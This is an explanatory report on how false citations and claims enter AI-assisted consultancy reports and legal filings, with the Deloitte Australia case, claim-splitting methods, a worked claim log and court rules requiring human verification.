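# Checking claims and citations in AI-assisted professional advice

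## Client documents written with AI and how their claims go wrong

In professional advisory work, clients pay people with specialist training for an analysis or opinion to act on. Examples include consultants' reports to government departments, legal briefs, tax opinions and property valuations. Many professionals now draft these documents with generative AI, which is software built on large language models that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Invented sources and false quotations have since turned up in reports from the largest consultancies and in a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

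Checking such a document means going through its claims. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, so one sentence may contain several. For example, "Payment suspensions doubled because of a software fault" contains two claims, that suspensions doubled and that the fault caused the increase. A source may support the first without supporting the second.

### From brief to delivery

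A client document usually starts with a brief, in which the client sets out the question and provides background material. Staff gather sources and put notes and documents into an AI tool, which produces a draft. Someone edits the draft, and a more senior colleague reviews it. Then the responsible professional, the named person who answers for the work, signs it or releases it to the client.

False claims can enter at nearly every stage. The client's own papers may be wrong, and the AI tool may invent a source or summarise a real one badly. An editor who cuts a qualification or moves a sentence away from its footnote can leave a claim unsupported without adding anything false. Formatting comes last, and it can now involve giving the footnotes back to an AI tool, possibly after the reviewer has finished.

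An error is easiest to catch straight after drafting, while the drafter still has the sources to hand. A citation check means opening each cited source and confirming that it exists, that the document identifies it correctly and that it supports the claim. The reviewer and the signatory can also catch errors, but only if they open the sources too, rather than just checking that the text makes sense. The client has the last chance. An error that all of them miss is an escaped error, which is left for outsiders to notice.

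### The Deloitte Australia case

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, to examine its Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework is the set of rules and software that automatically penalises people on welfare, for instance by pausing their payments. For a fee of about A$440,000, Deloitte was to compare the software with the law and policy behind it and set out options for improvement. Its final report is dated 4 July 2025.

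The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the computer code. Just before releasing its documents, the team used AI again for what Deloitte called publishing tasks. According to a letter from Deloitte dated 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance has since released, staff pasted in a prepared summary of a court case and asked for a shorter one. They also pasted in their source list and draft citations and asked the AI to complete the citations in line with a style guide. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but did not catch them all.

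The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also checked the footnotes. Emails it released under freedom-of-information law show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults on 1 July, three days before delivery. All twelve concerned broken links or page numbers. That kind of check cannot find an invented book if the footnote gives only an author, title and publisher, because there is no link to test.

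Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the report. It credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of, which had a title outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he told the Associated Press that either AI had "hallucinated" the book (made it up) or it was "the world's best kept secret". The Australian Financial Review raised the problems with the department and Deloitte on 22 August.

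In its first response, a draft media statement that afternoon, Deloitte conceded only that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". An official declined to approve the wording. That evening the firm assured the department in writing that only the footnotes and reference list contained errors. Five days later the newspaper raised a problem with a quotation from a judge. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier automated scheme for raising welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quotation appears nowhere in them.

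Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis. She also objected that Deloitte had not told her department that AI had caused the errors. She had learned this from the firm's letter to the Department of Finance, in which Deloitte said it had informed her department. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and it did.

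Deloitte supplied corrected documents on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer, and the department put them online on the Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed the use of AI for the first time, but the disclosure covered the code-analysis tool that the department had approved, not the late citation work that Deloitte had traced the errors to.

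The corrections also had problems. Deloitte had cited a nonexistent book by Crawford six times, at several page ranges. Its list of corrections replaced all six citations with the same chapter, which Crawford co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. In October, Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and two academics doubted that the works of theirs that it now cited were very relevant to the subject. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to the notice on its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

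By then Deloitte had changed its account of the checking. In September it had described a review that missed some errors, but in an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the partner responsible for the report was leaving by December, and that the Department of Finance had begun checking Deloitte's other work for the public service.

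Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, because much of the report is based on computer code, internal documents and interviews, and a finding that software has undetected defects does not depend on a law professor's book. But if the findings are just as well supported without the books, the books added no support and only made the argument look researched. Where a recommendation did rely on a cited work, removing that work was a reason to reconsider the recommendation.

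Deloitte had cited Terry Carney, a welfare-law scholar, in support of a recommendation about how to manage the system's development. The Australian Financial Review pointed out that Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and gave reasons for using modular software, but pointed to no passage in which Carney recommends it. Those reasons may be good, but they are Deloitte's own, and Deloitte had presented them in the footnote as Carney's research.

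Rudge concluded, more harshly, that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The released letters don't fully support that conclusion. Deloitte traced the false citations to the formatting work at the end, and they are evidence of weak checking, not of errors in the code analysis. But the main assurance that the rest was sound came from Deloitte itself, and its first assurance had lasted five days.

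### Five ways a citation can be wrong

The original report contains an example of each fault, and the released emails document them.

1. There is no such source. This is a fabricated citation, often called a hallucinated one. Deloitte cited a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*, complete with volume, issue and page range. Adams and the journal are real. The article is not.
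2. The name and the reference do not match. In three places Deloitte gave the Amato case a Federal Court number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.
3. The page is wrong. Deloitte placed one quotation from Amato at paragraph 30. It comes from paragraph 9.
4. The quotation is not what the source has. Often a word or two has changed. The words that Deloitte gave to "Justice Davis" are the extreme case, since none of them came from the judge's orders.
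5. The source is real but does not support the claim. This is a misrepresented source, and the Carney article is the example, although Deloitte disputed the charge. The citation was faulty twice over, because Deloitte also had the title wrong.

These errors take very different amounts of work to catch. Searching a library catalogue is enough to check for the first. Checking for the last requires someone to read the source and understand both it and the claim, and even then two competent people may disagree.

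They are also hard to count. GPTZero, a company that sells software for checking citations, ran the original report through its own product. Shmatko, Esau and Cui, in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, describe problems with more than 30 of the 141 citations and list 20 as probable hallucinations. Those 20 refer to only 13 works, because Deloitte cited some of them repeatedly. The department's staff found one of the 13, a paper on continuous auditing, although Deloitte had swapped the authors' first names and garbled the title. The total depends on whether such a citation counts as an invented source or a real one cited wrongly. GPTZero's software also passed the false title of Carney's article as genuine, because it had found that title online in a government document that analysed Deloitte's bad citations.

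### Why language models invent references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely fragment of text. References are among the most regular things people write: a surname, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal, a year and some numbers. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted reference to an article that doesn't exist. Unless the software around the model looks the reference up, nothing checks it against a catalogue. Asking a model to complete half-finished citations is risky, because the style guide requires a volume and page range and the model can fill in likely ones. This is probably part of what went wrong at Deloitte.

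The results usually contain real details. Shmatko and colleagues found that nearly all the false citations were distorted versions of a real source or mixtures of several. Deloitte credited a speech to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that combines those of Justice Melissa Perry and an academic, Natalie Cujes. Crawford did write a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and the two false titles under her name both begin with "The Rule of Law" and list her real publisher.

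Such a footnote gets past readers because it looks like the product of work. Before AI, a full and tidy reference was decent evidence that somebody had seen the source, and careless drafts usually looked careless. Now AI can produce a tidy reference without a source, and the prose around it reads just as smoothly where the model has guessed. Rudge could recognise the Crawford book as fake without searching a database because he worked at the same university as its supposed author. A civil servant reading the same page would have had to suspect the reference and then look it up. AI tools that search the web or a database as they write have less need to guess at references, but they can still attach a real source to a claim it doesn't support.

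### Later cases at Deloitte and other firms

Two later cases also involved Deloitte and paid work for governments. In Canada, the firm wrote a health-care report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described false studies attributed to real researchers. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, used internal emails to follow up the case. According to Canadian Accountant, the watchdog, the province's accounting body, declined to investigate because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP.

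The Western Australian government paid Deloitte to study a merger between three universities. This time Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, but the report still contained false references. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, also describes arithmetic errors, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million.

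| | Deloitte Canada | Deloitte, Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Health-care report for a provincial government, C$1.6 million | Cost-benefit study for a state government, A$166,000 |
| Faults alleged | Nonexistent studies under real researchers' names | Nonexistent references; wrong cost totals |
| Who found them | The Independent, a local news outlet | A Reddit post, then other critics; Guardian Australia found the wrong totals |
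| Firm's response | Helped the government draft its reply to The Independent | Called the references minor errors; agreed to correct and reissue |
| What followed | No investigation by the accounting body | Refund demand; suspension from state government work |

The government of Western Australia at first asked Deloitte only for a corrected report, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). It later sought a refund, and in November 2026 it suspended the firm from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

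Other firms have faced similar allegations. Stanciuc says KPMG and PwC had problems with AI-written reports in 2026, and also lists EY Canada and Accenture. Accenture blamed human error and said it had found no evidence of AI involvement. Human error is possible, since people miscopied references long before AI, and a wrong page number alone doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

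Paid client work should be distinguished from the reports that consultancies publish at their own expense to advertise their expertise. An invented source in a marketing report may mislead readers and will embarrass the firm, but no client has paid for the report or can ask for a refund. The firm may also not have reviewed the report as it would client work, so the report is weak evidence of which errors get through review in paid work.

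GPTZero found many of these cases, and each one advertises the checker it sells. Anyone can test its findings, at least for the Deloitte report, by looking up the citations it published. The cases don't show how common the problem is, because GPTZero looks for bad reports and has little reason to publicise clean ones.

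## Which claims need evidence, and what counts as evidence

Different kinds of claims need different checks. A library catalogue can expose an invented book, but not a wrong total or a weak recommendation. Even a short document contains many claims of different kinds. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found an average of about 50 to 60 claims in AI-written memos of around 1,000 words. They chose checks to suit each type of claim, for instance looking up reported figures and recalculating changes.

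### Types of claim and what supports them

Most claims in client work fall into nine types.

| Type of claim | What supports it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of law or a professional standard | The current text of the statute, judgment or standard | A blog post or AI answer that paraphrases the rule |
| Quotation | The same words at the cited place in the original | Another document that quotes them |
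| Published figure | The publisher's own table, for the right year and definition | A news story or consultancy report that repeats the figure |
| Client's own fact | A ledger, signed contract or system record | An AI summary of the client's emails |
| Calculation | A fresh calculation from checked inputs | An AI tool's assurance that the total is right |
| Summary of a document | The document itself, including the parts that the summary leaves out | A search excerpt |
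| Causal inference | Evidence for this cause over the other likely ones | Two changes that happened at the same time |
| Forecast | Stated assumptions and a method that someone else can rerun | Another forecast with no stated method |
| Recommendation | Supported findings, and reasoning that leads from them to the advice | A source on the same subject |

An AI answer can help a checker find a source but cannot replace one. Asking a second model adds little, because it may have been trained on the same text as the first and may produce the same likely answer. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that provides economic analysis for lawsuits, has a policy of not relying on information from AI unless it can verify the source. The Journal of Accountancy's *Drafting an AI policy that actually works* recommends checking AI-generated research and citations against primary texts such as the tax code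 and Treasury regulations.

Secondary reports are risky because they copy from each other. Five reports that give the same market size may all have taken it from a sixth, so a checker has to follow the citations back to whoever produced the number. The New Yorker advises its new fact-checkers not to trust books, which tend not to have been fact-checked, but to look for sources in their endnotes. Search excerpts are risky because they show only a few lines of a page and may leave out the exception to a rule.

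The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, also sets standards for other government auditors. Under GAO's *Requirements*, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from original documents rather than copies, from auditors' own observations or calculations rather than indirect sources, and from knowledgeable, unbiased outsiders rather than the organisation under audit. Auditors who use that organisation's information should find out what it did to ensure the information was reliable, and they may need to test the information themselves.

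Consultants often have neither the time nor the authority to test a client's records. They can instead attribute a claim to the client. An interview note is enough to support "Management told us that sales fell by 8%", but if the advice depends on sales having fallen, it also needs evidence that they did. Official statistics usually need less checking. GAO accepts that auditors may not need to verify figures that government agencies publish for purposes such as adjusting for inflation. An adviser who uses such a figure still has to check that the draft has the right number for the right year.

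Summaries are hardest to check when they report that something is absent. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that drafts legal answers and checks each claim against its cited source. In one draft, the system claimed that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property, citing a clause about revenue sharing. No single clause could support that claim, so someone has to read the whole contract, or at least search it, to check.

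A causal claim needs a reason to prefer the stated cause to other possible causes. Suppose complaints rose the month after a company installed new software, but the company had also cut its call-centre staff that month. The dates alone don't show which change was responsible. Nobody can yet compare a forecast with the outcome, so a reviewer has to check its assumptions and arithmetic. Changing an assumption can show whether the advice depends on it. A recommendation needs an argument, and a citation can supply only part of that argument.

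### Law reviews and magazines

Law reviews, which are academic law journals usually edited by students, had detailed routines for checking claims long before AI. *Citation Frustrations — and Solutions* (Dickerson, 2000) gives sample instructions for the students who check footnotes. They must see every source, preferably in print. They compare quotations word for word, correct the page numbers and make sure no later court has overturned a cited case. If a source is quoting something else, they identify the original.

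The students also check whether the source supports the statement, and how strongly. Legal writers indicate the strength with a "signal", a word such as "see" or "cf." in front of the citation, and the checker changes the signal if it overstates the support. After reading the sources, the checker looks for sentences that need a footnote but don't have one. The work is slow, and Dickerson mentions a common rule of thumb of ten footnotes a day for students who also have classes.

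Virginia Law Review's *Slatebook 2023–2024* (2023) calls for a page reference in nearly every citation. It also requires checkers to confirm a docket number, the number a court gives to a case, from a document with the court's filing stamp. A screenshot from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, is not enough.

Magazine checkers start from the text instead of the footnotes. New checkers at The New Yorker print out the article and underline all the facts, which means almost every word. One checker consulted ornithological sources because a short story mentioned yellow bird droppings. A former intern at *SHAPE* magazine recalled in Nieman Storyboard that every fact or quotation was highlighted and numbered to match a list of documents and telephone contacts.

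In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) described how she checked an article about Islamic State for *The Atlantic*. She asked the writer what worried him most, underlined the facts in his draft and went back to the people he had interviewed. He had written that the group's leaders would "remove themselves from Islam" if they failed to appoint a caliphate. One of his main sources had told him this, but softened his position when Rolzhausen asked. Two other people who knew the subject, one of them a Princeton scholar, thought the wording too strong. Checking the draft only against the writer's interview notes would have missed the problem.

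A law-review check mainly tests whether the sources support the text, while a magazine check tests whether the text is right. Advice to clients needs both, plus a test of the reasoning. Government auditing comes close to this with "referencing", which GAO's *Report Content* recommends. An experienced auditor from outside the audit checks the facts, figures and dates, and also checks that the evidence supports the findings and that the conclusions and recommendations follow from it.

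### Four rules for where to draw the line

The strictest rule is to check every factual statement. AI drafting strengthens the case for this rule, because a checker can't tell from the prose which details to look up. But advice can be wrong even when every fact in it is correct. In "Footfall is down and rent is up, so the shop should close," both facts may be correct, but the advice is still wrong if the shop makes a profit anyway. Peter Canby, who headed The New Yorker's checking department, told the Columbia Journalism Review that "fact-based opinions" were more complex to handle than plain facts. His checkers spoke up if an argument had "egregious missing ingredients".

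Checking a claim is also different from giving it a footnote. A blog post on TeachPrivacy criticizes law-review editors for wanting a footnote for nearly every proposition, giving "The earth revolves around the sun" as an example. *When a Rose isn't “Arose” isn't Arroz* (2019) also says that not every proposition in a law-review article requires a citation. Both complaints are about printed citations. Magazines check almost everything and usually print no footnotes, and an advisory firm can likewise keep most of its evidence in the file.

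Checking every authority and quotation is much easier to organise. Citations and quotation marks are visible, so two people marking up the same draft would pick out the same items. Errors in them are also the ones outsiders can most easily prove. Done properly, this check would have caught all five kinds of citation fault in Deloitte's Australian report. It would not have caught the wrong cost total in the firm's Western Australian study, because the total was a sum with no citation to check.

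Other firms might check only what the advice depends on, so that they spend their time where an error would do the most harm. GAO similarly ties the amount of checking to the significance of the information, and the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a "material impact" test. Under this rule, though, Deloitte could have skipped checking the books it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, which embarrassed the firm even though, by its own account, no finding depended on them. Someone also has to decide what the advice depends on, which is difficult when the reasoning isn't in the draft. In 1936 a managing editor at The New Yorker left that sort of decision to one person, defining the checkers' task as "Points which in the judgment of the head checker need verification."

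The least demanding rule is to check only what is disputed or surprising. Scholastica, a publishing platform for academic journals, gives authors a slightly wider version, that widely known facts may not need a citation unless they are disputed or central. Busy experts tend to read this way anyway, and it can work, as when Christopher Rudge spotted the false Crawford book. But many AI errors look ordinary, such as a wrong paragraph number in a footnote, so readers following this rule wouldn't check them.

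For that reason, surprise is probably the worst guide to errors in an AI draft. The two middle rules work better together because each covers the other's main gap. One would lead a firm to check the invented book because it has a citation, and the other would lead it to check the wrong total if the advice depends on it. A firm that used both would still leave some uncited background facts unchecked, but the advice would not depend on them.

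### Splitting sentences into claims

Whichever rule a firm adopts, its checkers have to decide what counts as one claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool splits this into several facts, including "France has population of 64.5 million". That version omits the date and the exclusion, so a checker who looked up the figure including overseas departments would mark it wrong. But if checkers treat the whole sentence as one claim, a wrong year makes all of it count as false.

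Liu and colleagues keep the core claim together with its conditions, but mark each part separately. They tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, comparing the method's accuracy scores with scores based on human judgments. With their main model, the average gap was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two older methods. The gain in scoring is small, but the format is also useful to people because it shows which part of a claim is wrong.

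*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives an AI model a procedure that people could also follow:

1. Decide whether the sentence contains anything that can be checked.
2. Rewrite it to make sense alone, with names and dates in place of "it" and "last year".
3. Note how its parts relate. A "because" is a claim of its own.
4. Split it.

*CREDENCE* (2026) adds some tests for the claims drawn from a sentence. Each claim should contain at most one assertion, and together the claims should cover the whole sentence. Every person or thing named in the sentence should appear in at least one claim, and no claim should repeat another.

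Splitting a sentence into claims shows how much of it the footnote supports. A footnote at the end seems to cover everything before it, but the writer may have found a source for only one part. In another example from Qian and colleagues, the draft contained the claim that either party could end a contract for material breach. The cited clause mentioned breach but did not specify "either party", so the system marked the claim as partly supported. The unsupported part could matter a great deal to a client that wanted to end the contract. Editing can cause the same problem, because a new sentence inserted just before an existing footnote appears to be supported by a source its writer never consulted.

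Tests on software suggest that splitting a claim into parts is not enough by itself. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that a typical claim contained two to four facts, and that checking them separately multiplied the cost by two to four but made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a reason. Splitting raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.06 when each part had its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by 0.07. People may not behave like these models, but copying one footnote into every row of a list still doesn't show a checker which parts the footnote supports.

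### Why omissions escape the check

A list of a document's claims doesn't include facts that the writer left out. Accuracy scores can even reward these omissions. Liu and colleagues point out that a text can score higher on the share of its claims that have support simply by making fewer claims.

Research on AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, shows that omissions are hard to confirm. In *One note in three* (2026), a verification panel confirmed 32.2% of 115 suspected errors in doses or measurements, but only 6.1% of 1,284 suspected omissions. It still confirmed more omissions (78) than wrong doses or measurements (37). Omissions are harder to confirm because someone has to judge what the note should have contained, while a wrong dose conflicts with something on record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports "omission blindness" in AI models that check clinical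 notes.

A document can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a reader may infer more from a logically sound claim than its premises support. A client who reads "Nine of the ten pilot sites cut their costs" may conclude that the scheme should be expanded, but the sentence could be accurate even if the tenth site lost more than the other nine saved.

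GAO tells auditors to disclose significant facts they know of if omitting them could mislead readers. To find such facts, a checker has to start from the source file rather than the draft and ask what in it might change the client's decision. An easy way to begin is to ask the author what worries them most, as Rolzhausen does.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A pharmacy chain pays an outside courier to deliver prescriptions and has asked a consultant whether it should run its own vans. The AI-assisted draft memo contains this paragraph, with a footnote to clause 14.2 of the courier contract after the third sentence:

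> The company spent £400,000 on couriers last year. Its own vans would cost £340,000 a year, saving £60,000. The courier contract allows the company to leave on 90 days' notice without charge. The company should therefore give notice now.

The four sentences contain six claims. A claim log has a row for each one, with the exact passage that supports it and the initials of the person who checked it.

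| Claim | Type | Source | Passage | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company spent £400,000 on couriers last year | Client's own fact | Purchase ledger | Year's total for the courier account | LM | Supported |
| 2. Its own vans would cost £340,000 a year | Forecast | Consultant's cost model | Nine drivers at £30,000 each; £70,000 for six vans | LM | Supported as an estimate; the memo must state the assumptions |
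| 3. The saving would be £60,000 a year | Calculation | Claims 1 and 2 | £400,000 − £340,000 | LM | Correct, if claim 2 holds |
| 4. The company can leave on 90 days' notice | Summary of a document | Signed courier contract | Clause 14.2 | TK | Supported |
| 5. It can leave without paying a charge | Summary of a document | Signed courier contract | None; clause 14.2 refers to exit charges in Schedule 3, which is missing from the file | TK | Unsupported |
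| 6. It should give notice now | Recommendation | Claims 3, 4 and 5 | The memo's reasoning | TK | Does not follow without claim 5 |

The result column works best with few categories and a short reason. Qian and colleagues used four verdicts in their system's log, and these agreed only weakly with those of two people with legal training. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a claim lacked full support. For AI-assisted work, the Journal of Accountancy also recommends recording the prompts, how staff verified the output and who reviewed it.

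Claim 5 could be true, since Schedule 3 might set the charge at zero, but nobody working on the memo has seen the schedule. The easy correction is to delete "without paying a charge", so that every factual claim left in the paragraph has support. The recommendation to give notice now would still be unsafe, because it depended on leaving being free.

TK therefore reads the rest of the contract and finds that it ends in twelve months anyway, which the draft omitted. If the company gave notice now, it could start using the vans in about three months, nine months earlier than if it waited for the contract to end. At £60,000 a year, those nine months are worth £45,000. If the exit charge is higher than that, the company would do better to let the contract run out.

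The revised memo recommends getting Schedule 3 from the courier first, and giving notice now only if the charge is below £45,000. It also states the assumptions behind the van costs, because the threshold depends on them. If the company needed a tenth driver, the annual saving would fall to £30,000 and the threshold to £22,500.

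## The view that whoever signs must check everything

Someone who signs a client document tells the reader that a competent person has read the sources and stands behind the text. Some people take this literally and believe that whoever signs must check everything and cannot pass the duty to an AI tool, a junior colleague or a software company.

Judges have done the most to develop this view, but some keen users of AI share it. One is Baskerville, a trial lawyer with a large practice in Colorado who often starts a brief from an AI draft. In *Rule 11 Is enough*, he asks how this differs from having an associate write the first draft, since he edits and signs the result either way and faces the same penalties if it is wrong.

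### Two English cases

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) set out the duty for lawyers in England and Wales. The court considered two cases together. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, wrote the grounds of a claim against a London council over temporary housing. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to house someone who has asked for a review of its decision, although under the section she cited a council "may" do so.

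The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and asked for copies. Forey drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor at the law centre that had hired her approved it after asking a paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we".

Forey denied using AI for her research, but the judges held that false citations are likely to breach a lawyer's duties however they arise. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

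Forey also argued that her legal points were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin that held the right product. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". Deloitte defended its Australian report in much the same way, but the argument is weaker in court, where a legal point is often correct because an earlier case decided it.

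In the second case, a man suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million had done his own legal research, partly with AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it in a witness statement without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. The client took the blame and apologised, but the High Court held that a lawyer may not rely on a client for the accuracy of citations.

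The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but the judges decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also have been at fault. A person is in contempt only if they know that the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness alone is not enough.

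A tax tribunal had suggested telling AI tools not to answer when unsure, but the High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk. Its judgment also describes the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited, and he asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking for them.

### Certificates in American courts

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, dealt with several AI-assisted briefs before it wrote a rule about them. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) gave a self-represented woman's misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing her appeal. Her brief cited eleven nonexistent decisions, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. In any future filing with the court, she must verify her citations and state under penalty of perjury whether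 she used AI.

In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled on an appeal by Kusmin Linda Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself in a discrimination claim against Frontier Airlines. ChatGPT had invented seven of the cases she cited, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026). The judges called her reckless for neglecting "an attorney's fundamental duty" to confirm that cited cases exist and support the argument, and to quote them accurately. They ordered her to pay the airline $1,000 and sent their order to the regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed. Two days later, in *Dodds v. Bridges* (2026), the same court only warned a man who appeared to have misused AI in his brief.

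The court proposed a general rule in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones that broke existing requirements. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) reports that the proposal drew few comments and that the court adopted it on 20 November, becoming the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule.

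The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) explains that a party that breaks it can lose the affected argument, the whole document or the appeal. The court can also impose fines, and РАПСИ adds that it can penalise the lawyer who signed, the client or both.

Some trial judges had already introduced their own certificates. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a list of court orders on AI, including several by federal judges in Colorado.

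| Court or judge | Who certifies | What they certify |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | The lawyer or self-represented party | A human has confirmed that the authorities exist and support the arguments, and that the quotations are accurate |
| Judge Nina Wang | Everyone who contributed to the filing | Whether they used AI, and that someone independently checked any part it generated |
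| Magistrate Judge Susan Prose | The person who prepared the filing | No AI drafting, or that "the filer or another human being" checked the AI's text in print or traditional databases |
| Magistrate Judge Kathryn Starnella, recommended in one case | Self-represented plaintiffs who had cited fake cases | A table listing each citation, where they found it, and that it exists and supports the point |

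Judge Wang's order could cover people whom a signing partner's certificate would not. At Deloitte, the staff who asked AI to complete the citations probably knew more than the partner did about where those citations came from. Under an order like hers, they would have been asked directly whether they had used AI, although they would still have had to realise that completing footnotes with it counted.

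Magistrate Judge Prose's wording allows someone other than the signer to read the sources. Accounts of the Tenth Circuit's rule also mention only review by a human, not specifically by the signer. In practice, then, lawyers in these courts can delegate the reading but are still responsible for the result.

Connecticut's state judges require independent verification of AI-produced citations and evidence, and may end the case of someone who ignores this, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that a federal court in Texas had a rule covering only self-represented litigants and announced a wider one in October 2025. A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was considering a requirement in November 2026, according to the Altoona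 Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). A federal court in North Carolina went further and required a certificate that nobody had used AI to help prepare the brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

### Who else can answer for a document

At least five others besides the signer may share responsibility for a false citation. People's roles determine what they can do about it, and the details vary by country and profession.

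| Who | Professional discipline | Contract, negligence and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Possible for a qualified professional, often not for other staff | The firm usually answers to the client for an employee's mistake and can discipline the employee |
| Reviewer | Depends on qualifications and on what the review covered | As for the drafter; an outside reviewer may have a separate contract and insurance |
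| Signing partner | Yes, including for delegated work | The client may have a negligence claim; the firm's insurance usually covers partners |
| Firm | Only where a regulator covers firms as well as individuals | Owes the client competent work under the contract; usually buys the insurance |
| Software supplier | None | Answers to the firm under their contract, which may limit what it has to pay |
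| Client | None from the adviser's regulator | May bear part of a loss caused by false information it supplied |

The English judges considered what each person had done. They found the paralegal in Forey's case blameless because she had passed every problem to her supervisor or to Forey and followed instructions. The supervisor, Victor Amadigwe, had not suspected that the cases were fake, and his law centre did not normally check a barrister's citations. But the council's solicitor had told him plainly that the cases did not exist. The judges referred him to his regulator over how he responded to this and whether he had made sure that Forey was competent to do the work.

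In the Qatar case, a barrister saw the documents before Hussain filed them and advised against the application, but did not point out the fakes. The judges didn't refer the barrister to his regulator, because he had not put the documents before the court and there was no note to settle a dispute about exactly what he had advised. A reviewer of client work can avoid such a dispute by writing down whether the review includes the citations.

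American judges have also penalised firms. Ropes & Gray lists two cases in which Judge Wang made a lawyer and their firm jointly liable for $3,000. In one of them, *Coomer v. Lindell*, she spared the clients because their lawyer had not told them he used AI. Using the firm's own software is no excuse either. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) mentions a case in which a federal court penalised three lawyers after their firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious.

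Outside court, it is usually up to the client to take action. A client who sues for negligence generally has to show that the adviser fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused a loss. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, has warned that careless use of AI can lead to such claims. But loss is hard to prove when the only fault is an invented footnote. If the recommendation would have been the same without it, the client may recover nothing.

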